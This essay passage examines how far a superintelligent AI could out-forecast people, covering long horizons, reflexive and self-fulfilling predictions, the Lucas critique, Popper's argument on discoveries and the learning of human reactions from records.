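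An AI's advantage in forecasting can shrink as it looks further ahead. Suppose a coalition government is either united or divided, and has a 10% chance of switching each month. An AI that has worked out that the coalition is united now can give a 90% chance that it will be united next month, but only 53% for a year from now. Someone who knows nothing about the coalition says 50% both times. By Metaculus's scoring, the AI is ahead on average by 37 points at one month and by 0.2 points at twelve.

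The AI's advantage disappears in this example because the changes are random. If the coalition were going to split over a budget deadline that only the AI had noticed, the AI would keep its advantage until the deadline, however distant. The number of months ahead is therefore a poor measure of how hard an event is to forecast. Astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries ahead, while measuring a chaotic system ten times more accurately extends the forecast by only a fixed amount of time.

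AI Impacts makes a similar criticism, and adds that finding good rules of thumb is itself difficult and that intelligence helps. The Swedish figures may also just reflect that politicians and chief executives need other qualities, such as charm, and so are selected less strictly for cognitive ability. AI Impacts concludes that the advantage over long periods may be smaller than one would expect, but not that it is close to zero.

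The contests do little to settle this dispute because most of their questions are settled within months. A typical one asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. Barak and Edelman would expect AI to do best on such questions, but AI is only level with professionals on them. Testing their argument would require scoring AI and people on the same questions a month, a year and several years ahead. Sotala's tournament figures showed that skill still helped after most of a year, at least among humans.

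AI may also be weaker on questions unlike those in the contests, such as conditional forecasts. One example, discussed in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), is how the chance of a stock market crash would change if one party won an election. About a year before that article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander spoke to thought the systems had improved but were still behind top superforecasters.

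Governments usually want to know whether a policy would cause an outcome. That is even harder to test, because nobody can rerun an election with a different winner. The institute is therefore trying AI systems on *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game about building civilisations, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

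In July Alexander asked two AI forecasting systems whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040, a goal some philanthropists are working toward. One gave a 7% chance and the other 8.8%. If donors believed these numbers and gave their money to something else, the project would become even less likely to succeed. A forecast that changes the outcome once people learn of it is called a reflexive prediction, and this doesn't happen with forecasts about planets or molecules.

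One might think that no public forecast could then be reliable. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that this is wrong. Suppose that voters bother less about voting when they expect a high turnout, so that announcing a turnout of x% produces a turnout of 70 − 0.5x. A forecaster who announces 70% gets 35%. To be right, the forecaster needs the announcement to equal the result:

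x = 70 − 0.5x, so x = 70/1.5 ≈ 46.7

Announcing 46.7% produces a turnout of 46.7%.

The same reasoning works without a formula. In this example, announcing 0% would be too low, because 70% would vote, and announcing 100% would be too high, because only 20% would. If turnout changes smoothly as the announcement rises, some announcement in between must be exactly right. A forecaster still has to know how voters react to find it, and a superintelligence might be better at working this out, but a much simpler method would also work here. Someone who first announced 70%, and then announced the previous election's turnout each time, would see turnouts of 35%, 52.5%, 43.8% and 48.1%, which get steadily closer to 46.7%. If turnout changed by more than one percentage point for each point of change in the announcement, each miss would be larger than the last, and the forecaster would need a better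 method.

Sometimes no public forecast can be right, however clever the forecaster, because people react to it. Suppose 60% of people vote when the turnout forecast is below 50%, and 40% vote otherwise. Turnout jumps at 50% instead of changing smoothly with the forecast, so no forecast comes true.

A person who always does the opposite of what they are told they will do is an extreme case. Announcing a probability instead of a definite prediction doesn't help. If the person presses a button whenever the announced chance that they will press it is below 50%, and otherwise leaves it alone, every forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points. A superintelligence that had to announce its forecasts could therefore do no better against this person than someone who said 50% every time.

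Other events pose the opposite problem, because more than one forecast would come true if people believed it. Suppose that 5% of a bank's customers withdraw their money when they expect few withdrawals, but 95% do when they expect a panic. Either figure would be a correct forecast, so a forecaster whom everybody believed would in effect choose whether the bank failed. Harford quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who also connects prediction with power, as saying that the only sure way to know where someone will be tomorrow is to make them be there.

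### Keeping the forecast private

A superintelligence could avoid these problems by telling nobody what it expects. The person who always does the opposite would have nothing to react to, so the AI could seal the prediction "will press the button" in an envelope and be right. This works only if the person can't deduce the prediction. Two equally capable AIs, each trying to do what the other doesn't expect, could be unable to predict each other even if both kept their predictions secret.

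The AI's forecasts are also hard to keep private once it uses them. If it expects a share to rise and buys a lot of it, the price rises and other traders notice. The founder with the Kalshi fortune never had to publish a forecast, but his system's bets moved prices until there was little left to gain.

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas described a different problem, now called the Lucas critique. Statistical relationships in past data often depend on what people expected at the time, so a government that tries to exploit one may destroy it. Suppose unemployment is 5% when inflation is what people expect, and falls by half a point for each point of inflation above what they expect. If people have expected 2% inflation for years, the records show 5% unemployment in years of 2% inflation, and 4% in years when inflation unexpectedly reached 4%. A government might keep inflation at 4% to lower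 unemployment, but people would soon expect 4%, and unemployment would return to 5%.

Keeping forecasts private doesn't solve this problem, because people are reacting to the policy, not to a forecast. A superintelligence that had learned only the pattern in the records would make the same mistake as the government. It would avoid the mistake by working out how people form their expectations. Extra intelligence should help with this, because it requires inferring the right law. Economists have tried to do it since Lucas's paper, and one difficulty is that if people had always expected 2%, the records wouldn't show how quickly they change their minds.

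The philosopher Karl Popper tried to prove that nobody can predict the course of history. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that history depends strongly on what people discover, and that nobody can predict the content of a future discovery, because anyone who could would already have made it.

Popper's argument is weaker against a superintelligence that keeps its discoveries to itself. Such an AI could already know a theorem that human mathematicians will find in ten years, and so could predict the discovery and some of its consequences. But it couldn't predict its own discoveries or those of an equally capable AI. If AI systems made most of the important discoveries, it couldn't predict most of the discoveries that shaped history, so Popper's conclusion would still largely hold.

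A forecaster can sometimes predict that a discovery will happen without knowing what it will be. Even this has proved difficult for AI research. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a list of famous math problems, by the end of the year. Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is on that list, with Claude in November. A single miss like this means little, because events with a 5% chance happen one time in twenty. But Alexander says that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, which is harder to attribute to luck.

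### Learning about people from records

A superintelligence that wanted to influence people would need to predict how they would react to what it says. One participant in the 2013 discussion thought an AI might need years of practice with real people to learn this kind of skill. AI Impacts suggests that people predict one another partly by imagining themselves in the other person's place, which works because human brains are alike. An AI built very differently might not be able to do this.

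The forecasting results somewhat support the reply that an AI could instead learn from the internet's records of human interactions. The language models inside the bots learned mostly from text, yet the bots now predict elections and diplomatic negotiations about as well as professionals. The bots can also practise on old questions, and Metaculus found in 2025 that reviewing a bot's reasoning on such questions was among the best ways to improve it.

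A forecaster only has to predict what others will do, but a negotiator has to predict how someone will answer an offer that nobody has made yet. A record of a house sale may show that the seller accepted £300,000, but it usually doesn't show whether they would have taken £290,000. A million similar records may not show it either, for the same reason that more school records don't show whether tutoring works. Some sellers later say online what they would have accepted. An AI that had read all of these accounts would know far more about sellers in general than any estate agent, but it would still have to make an offer to find out what a particular seller would accept.
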